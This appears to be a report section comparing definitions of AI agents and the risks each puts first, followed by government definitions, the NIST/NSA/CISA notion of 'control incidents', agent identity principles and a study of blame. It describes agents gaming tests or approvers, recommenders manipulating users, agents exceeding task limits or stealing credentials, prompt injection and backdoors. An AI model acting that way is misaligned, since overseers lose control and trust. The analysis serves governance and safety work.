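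## Which risks do other definitions put first?

Suppose a company gives a coding agent access to the code for its products. The agent reads and edits files, runs tests, searches the web and keeps notes for later tasks. An employee must approve its changes before they reach customers. Under the planning definition, the obvious worry is that the agent will put together a series of steps nobody has checked.

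But many people don't define agents by their plans. Some start from how best to explain a system's behaviour, or from what would make it behave differently. Others start from who controls the program, whom the system acts for, or how much supervision it gets. Each starting point makes some risks easy to notice and others easy to miss. (Only some of the researchers discuss risk directly, so the link between a definition and a risk is often an inference.)

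### Goals as explanations

The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that people can predict some systems well by treating them as if they had beliefs and desires, a strategy he called the intentional stance. For other things, physics works better. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss three of his examples in *Agents and Devices*. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a curve, so physics is more useful. The network that picks moves in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is a short and helpful description. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the room is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room at the right temperature".

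Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. An observer can describe a system as a device, with a rule that links inputs to outputs, or as an agent, with a goal that it mostly acts to achieve. The observer starts with a 50% probability for each description, watches the system, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

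If a robot's path has a 2% probability under the possible goals and a 0.5% probability under the possible rules, the probability that the robot is an agent is 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.005), or 80%. Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a small simulated world with walls and coloured balloons. Some paths better fitted a goal, such as reaching the red balloon, while others better fitted a rule. The triangle could switch goals occasionally and still count as an agent.

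This approach includes systems that may not plan at all, such as AlphaGo's network, which can play well without searching ahead. It also doesn't depend on what the developer intended, so it is good at revealing unintended goals. If "make the tests pass" predicts the coding agent's edits better than "fix the bug" does, the company has a specification-gaming problem. But the approach could miss unreliable systems. A coding agent so erratic that no goal predicts its edits would count as a device, and it could still wreck the repository.

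### A mouse, some ice and some cheese

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe completely, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square the rest of the time. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

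0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left, with probability 0.30. It should go right. An experimenter can now change the ice, the cheese or both, and let the mouse learn about the change over repeated trials.

| Mouse ends up where it meant to go | Cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese, going right | Chance of cheese, going left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of the time | 90% of the time | 70% | 30% | Right |
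| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% | Right |

A mouse that switches sides as the table predicts is an agent, while a clockwork mouse that always goes right isn't, because it would keep going right in the second row. Both would do equally well in the first row, so anyone who watched only that row couldn't tell them apart. Kenton and colleagues raise this as one objection to Orseau's method, which relies only on what a system actually does. They also point out that when a system has very few possible actions, describing it by a goal can't be much shorter than listing what it does.

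A further experiment distinguishes what the mouse wants from what only helps it get what it wants. If the mouse has the same chance of getting cheese wherever it ends up, it stops responding to changes in the ice. This shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

On this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by trial and error the same way, because a trained system usually stays fixed until someone retrains it. A language-model agent is harder to classify. Its parameters are fixed too, but if it reads in the company's documentation that a certain command now erases the test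 server, a good coding agent will stop using that command. It seems to count as an agent for any change it can read about and understand.

### A recommender that changes its users

The causal test is most useful for identifying what a system is trying to influence. Some researchers worry that software for recommending articles or videos could push people towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are more predictable and so easier to get clicks from. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding the software for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. They judged this safe because changing the user's opinions would no longer bring any reward.

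Kenton and colleagues found that this design's safety depends on where the user model comes from. Developers commonly train such models on past clicks, which already reflect how recommendations change people. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the model's predictions would change, and so would the software's policy. By the causal test, the software may therefore be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way, even though those opinions aren't part of its reward. It can do this without planning, so the planning definition might not cover it.

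The equivalent worry for the coding agent would be that it learns to write changes that look good to the employee who approves them. The company could test this by changing what the employee pays attention to and seeing whether the agent's work changes in ways unrelated to fixing bugs.

The proof that the method finds the right agents assumes that they always choose optimally, which no coding agent does. If a person and a robot share the same objective, the method assigns all their decisions to a single agent, so it could hide whether the employee or the coding agent was responsible for a bad change. The method also doesn't measure damage. Like the clockwork mouse, a script that overwrites the repository every night doesn't count as an agent, however much it destroys.

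*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on the causal definition because that definition describes how a system functions and requires no claim about inner experience. The paper applies the definition to whole systems of people, agents and their surroundings, which raises the question of where one agent stops and another begins.

### Where does the agent end?

Kenton and colleagues accept that their test depends on which variables the experimenter includes. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every part of agency depends on choices like this. They use four conditions for agency: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to pursue that goal. To decide whether a system meets these conditions, an observer needs a reference frame, which is a set of choices about what to count.

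An observer could say that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees has the goal "set the temperature to 20", or that a rock has the goal of rolling down a hill. The observer needs some principle for dismissing these goals as meaningless. Adaptation raises a similar problem. A program that follows a fixed rule behaves differently in different situations, but always behaves the same way in the same situation. Whether it adapts depends on which changes in behaviour the observer counts.

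The choice of the agent's boundary affects risk most directly. The coding agent's model needs its scaffold to edit a file. If the boundary also includes the employee who approves changes, the agent is a small team. A company that tested only the model could conclude it was harmless and then give it tools.

Kenton and colleagues describe a case in which drawing an agent's boundary in the wrong place hides a risk. In a common type of learning system, a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an "actor" uses those predictions to choose actions. Together, they try to influence their surroundings. Someone who treats only the critic as an agent would miss this, because the critic's only objective is to predict accurately.

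*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if agency depends on the frame, it is a property of the observer's perspective, not of the system. The paper proposes three classes of information processing and attributes genuine agency only to systems in the highest. The objection goes a bit too far, because a train's speed also depends on a frame, and engineers measure it easily by agreeing to use the track as the reference. However, nobody has agreed on an equivalent for agency, and Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame. Their argument is also purely philosophical, and they say a formal proof is still to come.

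This view can help people avoid examining the wrong system, but they can't use it to rank the coding agent's risks until someone has chosen a frame.

### Who decides the next step?

Software developers usually draw a more practical boundary, between what a person has programmed and what the model decides. Anthropic and LangChain both define agents in roughly this way. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent in more detail, as a system that receives a task in ordinary language and uses a language model to determine the actions, their order and their number while the program runs. This definition includes systems that decide on one step at a time and never plan ahead, but excludes chess engines and classical planners, which have no language model.

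The paper calls the resulting sequence of steps an execution path. The path can change from one run to the next, so a company can't review it in advance. As with the deleted photos, whether a step is acceptable depends on the steps before it. The coding agent may need to read a customer's record to reproduce a bug, and it may need to search the web for an error message, but it shouldn't paste part of the record into the search.

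Defining agents by program flow therefore puts the risk of unforeseen sequences of steps first, much as the planning definition does. This can hide the risks of systems whose steps are fixed. Suppose another company's software sends every bug report to a language model and automatically installs whatever fix the model writes. The order of steps never changes, so the software isn't an agent under this definition. But it could easily be more dangerous than the coding agent, because a bad fix goes straight to customers.

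### Acting on someone's behalf

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the judge Lord Herschell, who complained in 1897 that no word was "more commonly and constantly abused" than "agent". In the common law, agency is a relationship in which two people agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. The US *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of this law, does not accept computer programs as agents in this sense, at least for now, and treats them as instruments of the people who use them.

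Kolt defines AI agents as systems that can plan and carry out complex tasks with limited human involvement. He uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify the problems such systems might cause. By contrast, "agentiality", which Bent quotes from a 2024 work by Whitt, depends on delegation by definition. It measures how far a system is authorised to represent its user.

Kolt's example is a user who tells an agent to make a million dollars on a retail website in a few months, starting with $100,000. The user hasn't said whether the agent may use any website, how often it must report back, or whether it may hire other agents. Kolt groups these problems under four headings, which also apply to the coding agent:

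- information: the agent may know that it skipped a test, while the employee sees only that the code works
- authority: "fix the login page" may or may not include permission to change how the company stores passwords
- loyalty: the agent should serve the company's interests, and not, for example, favour a supplier's paid software
- delegation: the agent may pass part of the work to another agent that the company knows nothing about

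Companies manage similar problems with employees through bonuses, supervision and the threat of dismissal. Kolt argues that these may work badly on AI agents. A bonus might not change how an agent does its task, people can't easily supervise agents that work so fast, and it is unclear how anyone would punish one. Delegation makes this harder. According to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), agents pass instructions and credentials to one another in chains, but companies rarely verify who trusts whom or settle who is accountable.

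A definition based on delegation could include a very simple program, such as a script that pays approved invoices for the company, but it fits badly when a system acts for nobody. Kolt quotes the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, who says that agents people set running and then forget are like space junk. A focus on loyalty can also hide harm to other people. The travel agent that holds five refundable seats is perfectly loyal to its user, but other travellers find the flights full. Kolt answers that agents should respect wider social interests as well as their users', but this duty goes well beyond what a principal normally expects.

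Lawyers disagree about whether agency law should apply to AI. Chopra and White suggest that the case for applying it gets stronger as systems become more autonomous. Chesterman replies that this is when agency law stops being useful, because a principal isn't liable when an agent exceeds its authority, and those are the cases where liability is most needed.

### Matters of degree

Some researchers avoid a sharp line between agents and other systems. In a white paper for OpenAI, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, define "agenticness" as how far a system can reach difficult goals in complicated surroundings, adapting as it goes, while people supervise it only lightly. This gives them four things to measure:

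- goal complexity: how hard the goals would be for a person, and how varied they are
- environmental complexity: for example, whether a task involves several tools, fields or groups of people
- adaptability: how well the system copes with the unexpected
- independent execution: how reliably it works with little human help

The 2023 paper puts accountability first. In its main example, a user who isn't in Japan asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the company that deployed it could have required approval for purchases, the user could have refused to let it buy things, and the airline could have asked for a person's consent. Each can therefore blame the others. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated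 direct harm, so that someone has a reason to prevent it.

Chan and colleagues also used four dimensions in 2023. Bent's summary includes two of them, long-term planning and directness of impact, which means how far a system affects the world without a person in between. The coding agent's impact is less direct than the automatic bug-fixer's because an employee checks the coding agent's changes. A framework like this draws attention to harm that happens before anyone can intervene.

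Bent sets three minimum criteria and rates systems that meet them as threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal complexity and temporal coherence. On environmental interaction, a factory robot with a fixed set of movements ranks below a delivery robot that picks actions to suit the situation, and a system that combines tools in new ways ranks above both.

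Her main concern is confusion, because researchers who assume different definitions build tests that can't be compared, and policymakers may rely on an outdated definition. She says Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's (2025) framework focuses more directly on governance, while hers is meant to work across research, testing and system design.

A graded definition can describe a coding agent as very adaptable but closely supervised, which a yes-or-no definition can't. But its dimensions, like the five levels of Mitchell and colleagues, don't directly measure what a system can access or damage.

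### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang instead grade agents by how much the user does. They distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it could be highly autonomous if it ran all day without supervision. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

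The company could therefore set up the same coding agent, with the same model and tools, in five ways:

- operator: the employee plans the repair and asks the agent for help with particular parts
- collaborator: the employee and the agent share the planning and the work, and the employee can take over any part
- consultant: the agent plans and does the work, and asks the employee for advice and preferences; the employee can comment or pause it but may be unable to take over
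- approver: the employee's role is to approve what the agent wants to do
- observer: the employee only watches

This differs from Mitchell and colleagues' five levels, which depend on how much of the program the model controls. Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could issue "autonomy certificates" to tell other developers and agents how an agent behaves.

The scale puts loss of oversight first, along with the slower risk that people lose skills they no longer practise. The operator or collaborator role may therefore be better for a junior programmer, even if the agent could do the whole job. The scale's weakness is that a user's nominal role can differ from what the user actually does. An employee who approves 200 changes a day without reading them is in practice an observer. The user's role also doesn't show how much is at stake.

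### One coding agent under ten definitions

The table applies each definition to the company's coding agent. Most of the verdicts are inferences from the definitions' wording. In the last column, a risk "comes first" if the definition makes it the most natural one to look for.

| Definition | Is it an agent? | To what degree? | Which risk comes first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues: makes context-specific plans | Yes | Top of five levels, unless its limits hold | Harmless steps combine to cause harm |
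| Orseau and colleagues: a goal explains its behaviour best | Probably | A probability | It pursues an unintended goal |
| Kenton and colleagues: would adapt if its actions had other effects | Yes, for changes it can learn about | No degrees | It influences the employee as a means to its goal |
| Abel and colleagues: depends on the frame | Yes with its scaffold; the model alone is doubtful | Depends on the frame | The company tests the wrong system |
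| *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*: a model determines the steps | Yes | No degrees | It takes a path nobody reviewed |
| Delegation: acts for someone | Yes in the loose sense; no in law | By how much authority it has | It exceeds its authority |
| Chan and colleagues: several dimensions | Partly | Less direct impact while an employee checks its work | Harm arrives before anyone can intervene |
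| Shavit and colleagues: adaptable, with little supervision | No sharp line | High adaptability, limited independence | Nobody is accountable |
| Bent: three criteria, five dimensions | Yes, since it keeps notes between tasks | High on environmental interaction, lower on autonomy | People test or regulate it on wrong assumptions |
| Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Yes | User as approver | The employee stops checking properly |

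Nearly all the definitions count the coding agent as an agent, but they differ much more in the last column.

### Do definitions determine which risks people worry about?

People who define agents in similar ways can still have different priorities, although the table might suggest that the definition determines the risks. Kolt and Mitchell and colleagues both define agents by planning, though Kolt adds carrying out the plan with little supervision. Mitchell and colleagues worry most about agents that escape human control, while the first problem Kolt analyses is that users may know less than their agents do. Kolt also helped write the 2024 proposal to prohibit some long-term planning agents, in which the main danger is again loss of control. He seems to have changed his emphasis because he was asking a different question.

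The practices that Shavit and colleagues recommend are further evidence against the strong claim. They include requiring approval for some actions, monitoring agents automatically and being able to shut them down. Shavit and colleagues note that many or all of these practices would apply under many other definitions. That seems right, because the company would want to be able to stop its coding agent whichever definition in the table it preferred.

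People can also start with a risk in mind and choose a definition to suit it. Mitchell and colleagues wanted to argue that some agents are too dangerous to build, and Kenton and colleagues say that safety concerns motivated their work. A table that matches definitions to risks can't show whether the definition or the risk came first.

The weaker claim, that definitions influence what people pay attention to, has better support. In the recommender example, a more careful test for agency led researchers to doubt a design that others had judged safe. But everyone involved was already worried about manipulation, so the test changed their view of the design without identifying a new risk.

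Definitions matter more when they decide which systems people review. If a company reviews only "agents" and defines them by program flow, it won't review the automatic bug-fixer, however dangerous it is. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) discusses Bent's concern that a misdirected definition could lead policymakers to the wrong approach. Bent's evidence is that people in public policy have already cited the definition that includes agentiality. This shows that definitions spread from researchers to policymakers, but not that a bad policy resulted.

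Researchers could test this directly at fairly low cost. They could describe the same coding agent to several groups of risk analysts, give each group a different definition of an AI agent, and compare which risks each group lists and in what order.

### One definition or several?

The best argument for a single definition is that it would make results comparable. If two research teams say their agents are safe but mean different things by "agent", nobody can combine their findings. Lassiter and Bent give the same reason for their view that scholars and policymakers need a standard set of evaluation methods. A single definition would also make it harder for a company to advertise its product as an agent and then argue in court that it is only a tool.

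But the definitions serve different purposes. The causal test can reveal that a recommender is influencing its users, but a court can't run experiments like the one with the mouse on every product it considers. Agency law can help decide who should pay for a mistake, but it doesn't explain why the system made it. A product designer may find the five user roles more useful than either. A single definition would also carry its omissions into every use. If it were based on program flow, no test or rule for agents would cover the automatic bug-fixer.

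*Towards Agentic AI Governance* compares the disagreement over how to define AI agents to the one over privacy, which the legal scholar Daniel Solove called "a concept in disarray". The comparison is somewhat encouraging, because many countries have passed privacy laws without agreeing on what privacy is.

Several definitions therefore seem better than one, as long as people say which they are using and why. Comparing systems depends more on describing them in the same terms than on sharing a definition. Those terms are what a system can access, which of its actions need approval, how long it runs, and who is accountable for it. Bent's dimensions cover some of this but would need to include access and accountability. Two people could then disagree about whether the coding agent is an agent and still agree that it can rewrite the company's payment code but can't release it without an employee's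 approval.

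## Which definitions do governments use, and what follows from them?

In March 2026, Osmond and Jego found no widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI in any major treaty, statute or regulation. Governments either regulate agents under general AI laws or describe them in non-binding guidance. The wording still matters because a company can use it to work out whether the rules or advice apply to its product.

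### From multi-step planners to all AI systems

In January 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, asked the public for information about securing AI agents. It reportedly limited the request to agents that can cause persistent changes outside themselves, which is close to Bent's requirement of a lasting effect on the environment. That scope covers the Lisbon agent, which buys tickets, but not a chatbot that only writes itineraries. Agents that only read are harder to classify, since a web search may change nothing but still leak a customer's details. The request imposes no duties, so its scope mainly affects which problems people raise in their responses.

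Singapore published a framework for agentic AI in the same month. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* quotes it as covering "systems that can plan across multiple steps to achieve specified objectives, using AI agents". The framework says that people don't agree on what an agent is, but that agents usually plan and act with some independence to achieve a user's goal. Of the official definitions here, this is the closest to Mitchell and colleagues' definition, and it avoids two problems with theirs. It mentions acting, which probably excludes the itinerary chatbot, and it doesn't require a non-deterministic environment, so nobody has to decide whether a sealed test machine is one. As a model framework, it offers companies recommendations and creates no legal duties.

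CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* on 1 May, together with the National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Strategic Partnerships' *Federal cybersecurity officials urge safeguards for agentic AI deployment* (2026) describes the agents as software built on language models that plans, decides and acts autonomously. By that description, the guidance doesn't cover classical planners. Its main recommendation, quoted in TinyFish's *Five Eyes to Enterprises*, is to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency. According to TechInformed, it also recommends keeping a registry of trusted agents and denying access to all others.

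The EU's AI Act covers any "AI system" and has no separate category for agents. Osmond and Jego summarise its definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy and infers how to generate outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. This definition includes both the itinerary chatbot and the coding agent. A booking script that follows only rules a programmer wrote probably isn't covered, because it doesn't infer anything. A company's duties depend on the system's risk category, its intended purpose, and whether the company is the "provider" that develops the system or the "deployer" that uses it.

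Osmond and Jego think this fits agents badly, because nobody can predict the steps an agent will take. But regulators can often judge a purpose without knowing the steps. Software for choosing job applicants has the same purpose whichever files it opens first. The problem is more serious for a general-purpose agent. A company might buy one to book travel, and an employee might then ask it to shortlist applicants.

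They also say the Act gives no clear way to divide liability when a company takes a freely available model, puts it in a loop and connects it to a live database. But by their own summary of the roles, such a company has arguably developed a new system and become its provider.

The table applies these definitions to three systems from earlier sections, including the automatic bug-fixer, which always follows the same steps. The verdicts are inferences from the definitions' wording.

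| Official text | Itinerary chatbot | Automatic bug-fixer | Coding agent | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US request for information | No | Yes, if it counts as an agent | Yes | No duties |
| Singapore's framework | Probably not | No | Yes | Voluntary recommendations |
| *Careful Adoption* | Probably not | Doubtful | Yes | Voluntary security advice |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Legal duties, depending on purpose and role |

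Two European texts, one from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, and the other a European Commission report, reserve "agentic AI" for systems in which several agents work together. Osmond and Jego rightly object that a single agent with tools can do as much damage. Neither text is binding, and a company can't avoid data protection law by using one agent instead of several.

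### What counts as a control incident?

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a guide for organisations that train or test powerful agents. The guide refers to "SI agents", where SI stands for super intelligence. As ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains, a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The agencies' use of the term therefore doesn't imply that these agents are smarter than people.

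The agencies define an SI agent as a system that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them autonomously to reach a given goal. Such an agent typically consists of a generative model and a scaffold that gives it tools, and may contain several sub-agents. The definition doesn't mention planning. Planning matters more to the intended audience, mainly organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA specifically mentions unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. The guidance is voluntary and may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

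Its central term is "control incident". An event qualifies if it meets these conditions:

- one or more agents take significant action
- neither the operator nor an attacker directed them to take it
- the action compromises a policy, control or security measure, whether explicit or implicit
- the operator imposed that measure to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight

It can happen in training, testing or ordinary use, even if it affects nobody outside the organisation. A "near-miss" is an event that created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of this but did not lead to it.

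The July attack on Hugging Face easily meets these conditions, since the test's instructions limited the agents to one flaw in one program. If the Lisbon agent cancels the user's other trip, that probably qualifies too, because a request to book one trip implies leaving the others alone. The agent that holds five refundable seats and releases four inconveniences other travellers, but it doesn't breach any limit unless the operator has a rule against it. So the term covers loss of control, but not every harmful action.

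The agencies contrast a control incident with a "cybersecurity incident", which US law defines by the threat to information or a computer system, or by a violation of security rules. The source of a control incident is an AI system, whether or not the target is a computer system. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers, but a control incident can also involve an unauthorised payment, a message to an outsider or the movement of a machine.

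The definition is less clear about instructions from other agents. In the attack at Hugging Face, one agent gave other agents hundreds of assignments. If that agent counted as an adversarial source, the other agents' actions would be "instructed" and the definition would exclude much of the attack. The agencies presumably don't want this, since they define an incident as the work of "one or more" agents.

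### When an attacker gives the instructions

The agencies don't count it as a control incident when an agent obeys an instruction hidden in a hotel review, because they treat the attacker's instruction as an instruction. They say the same about a backdoored model, which someone has secretly altered to misbehave when it meets a particular trigger. The definition also excludes cases where an operator tells an agent to rob a bank. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* frames the question as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

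This distinction is nearly the same as the one between safety and security risks, and there are good reasons to make it. A developer who wants to know whether training has produced agents that exceed their limits needs a count that leaves out attacks. Because the numbers are small, a few mistakes in that count can change the rate substantially. One laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, according to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* ("An American warning: what if AI gets out of control?"). If three of the six had been attacks, the published rate would be twice the true one.

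But the person who has to apply the distinction may not have the information it requires. An article from the news site BleepingComputer, summarised by Lebanon24, points out that an investigator often doesn't know at first what an agent was trying to do, but has an identity, a set of permissions and a record of actions. The article's sponsor, BeyondTrust, sells identity security and so has an interest in making identity the answer, but the difficulty is real.

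Suppose a coding agent read 300 web pages, opened a file of passwords and sent the file to an unknown address. An employee may have told it to do this, or one of the pages may have contained a hidden instruction. The agent may also have been trying to fix a bug and concluded that an outside service needed the passwords. The log of its tool calls could be identical in all three cases.

To tell them apart, the investigator needs everything the agent read, including pages that may have changed since. Even if the investigator finds a hidden instruction, the agent might have sent the file without it. To check, the investigator could replay the task many times on an isolated copy of the system, with and without the suspicious page. If the agent sends the file in 12 of 20 runs with the page and in none without it, the page is very probably the cause. If it sends the file in five runs with the page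 and four without it, the page probably isn't the cause. A backdoor is harder to find, because its trigger can look like ordinary text and the evidence may be in the model's training.

Some events will also have mixed causes. An attacker's hidden instruction might tell an agent to email a file, and when the mail server rejects the message, the agent might find an administrator's password and upload the file instead. The attacker didn't ask it to steal a password. The agencies say only that instructed actions aren't the "primary cause" of a control incident, so the password theft and upload could still count as one.

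Responders therefore have to stop the agent before they can classify what it did. The classification still matters afterwards, because a cybersecurity incident may trigger a legal duty to report to CISA, whereas the agencies ask for voluntary reports of details specific to control incidents.

NIST's guidance mainly addresses the organisations that run AI agents, so it matters less to an outsider whose data an agent took. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that it leaves victims dangerously exposed. Parnes co-founded a security company, so he too has a commercial interest. His criticism is fair about the audience, but the guidance does recommend that organisations coordinate with affected parties, and victims can look elsewhere for advice. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that in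 early December CISA issued separate guidance on defending against AI-driven attacks.

### Treating the agent as an identity

Eleven days after the October guidance, NIST published ten principles that don't depend on why an agent acted. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), by Booth and three co-authors, sets them out, and Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the approach. Each agent should have its own identity, distinct from those of the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke. Its permissions should be kept separate from its decisions about what to try, and it shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions.

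In the password example, software that enforces these principles would block the agent from opening the file unless its task required that access. It would do so whether the idea came from an employee, a web page or the agent's own plan. If the agent did have access, the log would at least show which agent acted and who launched it. If the agent had no separate identity, the log might show only the employee's name, because people often share their credentials with their agents.

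NIST reached these principles without first settling what an agent is. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), the concept paper that began the project in February, asked readers how AI agents differ from other software agents and drew more than 600 responses. In August, NIST wrote that many of the weaknesses had troubled identity management for decades. This supports a broad scope, since the automatic bug-fixer needs limited credentials as much as the coding agent does.

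The project has gaps, however. It originally left out agents from untrusted outside sources, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, so a hotel would have got little help in deciding whether to deal with a stranger's AI travel agent. NIST accepts that current technology can't meet every principle. An agent can also do harm within its permissions. If it is allowed to email job applicants and read their files, a valid identity won't stop it from sending one applicant's details to another.

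An agent is "accountable" if its identity leads back to a person or company that can answer for the damage. The agent itself can't pay compensation, and US agency law treats it as an instrument. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, says the starting point is to distinguish agents from people and establish who delegated what to them. He also warns that too many requests for approval can cause "consent exhaustion".

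### Do official definitions humanise software?

Osmond and Jego surveyed eleven public and private definitions and concluded that the most common error was attributing human thought to software. They worry, though their evidence is mixed, that a regulator who believes an agent "reasons" will try to govern its judgement instead of its permissions.

The charge fits the European Commission's report best. It defines reasoning as "contextual decision-making to make judgment calls and weigh tradeoffs", which could also describe what a human judge does. The government of New South Wales writes that agents "perceive, plan, reason, decide, learn and act autonomously". It adds that agents adapt continuously through learning, and Osmond and Jego reply that the model's parameters usually stay fixed after release. They are right about the model, but they also say that the system hasn't changed at all.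 A system that saves notes from each task can behave differently a month later, and an auditor would want to know about that change.

Other texts are worded more carefully than the charge suggests. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) refers to systems "mimicking some types of reasoning and planning", and mimicking reasoning isn't the same as reasoning. The ICO also warns about a system "being given access to personal data beyond what is necessary". This wording points to the person who gave the access, as Osmond and Jego want regulators to do. For Singapore, they quote a general framework from 2020, which says AI seeks to "simulate" human traits, rather than the agentic framework published two months before their article. NIST's older risk framework, also in the survey, defines an AI system as an engineered or machine-based system that generates outputs, without mentioning thought.

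They also object to the European Data Protection Supervisor's warning that agents might "autonomously determine new uses for personal data", which they read as treating the software like a sentient employee. But software doesn't have to be sentient to do this. If a coding agent pastes a customer's record into a web search, it has put the data to a use nobody chose.

They propose defining an agentic system as one that "pursues defined goals by autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions". Perceiving and planning are two of the verbs they criticise New South Wales for using.

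Words such as "plan" are hard to avoid because mechanical descriptions leave out too much. "The model predicted the next token" is equally true of a chatbot that wrote a poem and an agent that broke into a server. A regulator can learn what to look for from "The agent planned a way around the network filter." Some of these words also have technical meanings that imply no inner life, as "plan" does in McDermott's work. Describing a coding agent as planning usually passes Wooldridge and Jennings's test, because a purely mechanical account would be impractical. "Judgment call" adds little to "selects an action" and could suggest that the software bears responsibility.

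### Whom do people blame?

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how an AI system's autonomy affects whom people hold responsible. British and American participants recruited online read a short story about a user, an AI system and a series of hacked bank accounts. They rated, from 0 to 100, each party's causal role, blame and ability to foresee the outcome. They also judged how likely the outcome would have been without each party.

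In the first study's story, the user asked the AI to make money and the AI chose to hack the accounts. The 50 participants rated how much each had caused the losses, giving the AI an average of 80 and the user 42. The second study compared this story with two others. In one, the user told the AI to hack the accounts. In the other, the AI set itself the goal of gaining power and then chose hacking as a way to get money.

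| Who chose what | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the method | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the method | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

The large shift came when the AI chose the method. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference to its causal rating. Each group had just over 50 people. (The reported group sizes add up to 162, although the paper says 159 people were recruited, but a discrepancy of three can't explain gaps this large.)

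These ratings suggest that ordinary people make a distinction much like the one that defines control incidents, since they hold the user far less responsible for a method the user didn't ask for. But they don't treat the AI just like a person. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking, participants consistently judged the human to have the larger causal role, even when the two did the same thing.

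The stories in the experiment differ in what the AI did as well as in how they describe it, so the experiment doesn't show that humanising language shifts blame. A direct test would change only the wording. One group would read that the agent "decided to hack the accounts", and another that the software "generated and ran commands that hacked the accounts". The ratings also come from members of the public who read a few lines of fiction, whereas a court would have evidence, legal rules and lawyers on both sides.

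Two other results bear on Osmond and Jego's concern. When Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model and an agentic component, participants considered the agentic component the greater cause. That is roughly where Osmond and Jego think regulators should look. When the story included the developer, participants gave the developer a large causal role and reduced the user's, but not the AI's. People can therefore see an AI system as choosing its own methods and still hold its developer responsible, at least if someone tells them about the developer.

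## How does the definition decide what is tested?

An official definition determines which products a rule covers. In testing, a definition affects which systems the tester includes, which conditions they change and which results they count as success. The test doesn't measure anything outside those choices.

Suppose four teams test AI travel agents, each using a different definition of an AI agent. Each team's choices below are inferred from the wording of its definition.

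| Definition | Systems included | What the team varies | What counts as success | What goes unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
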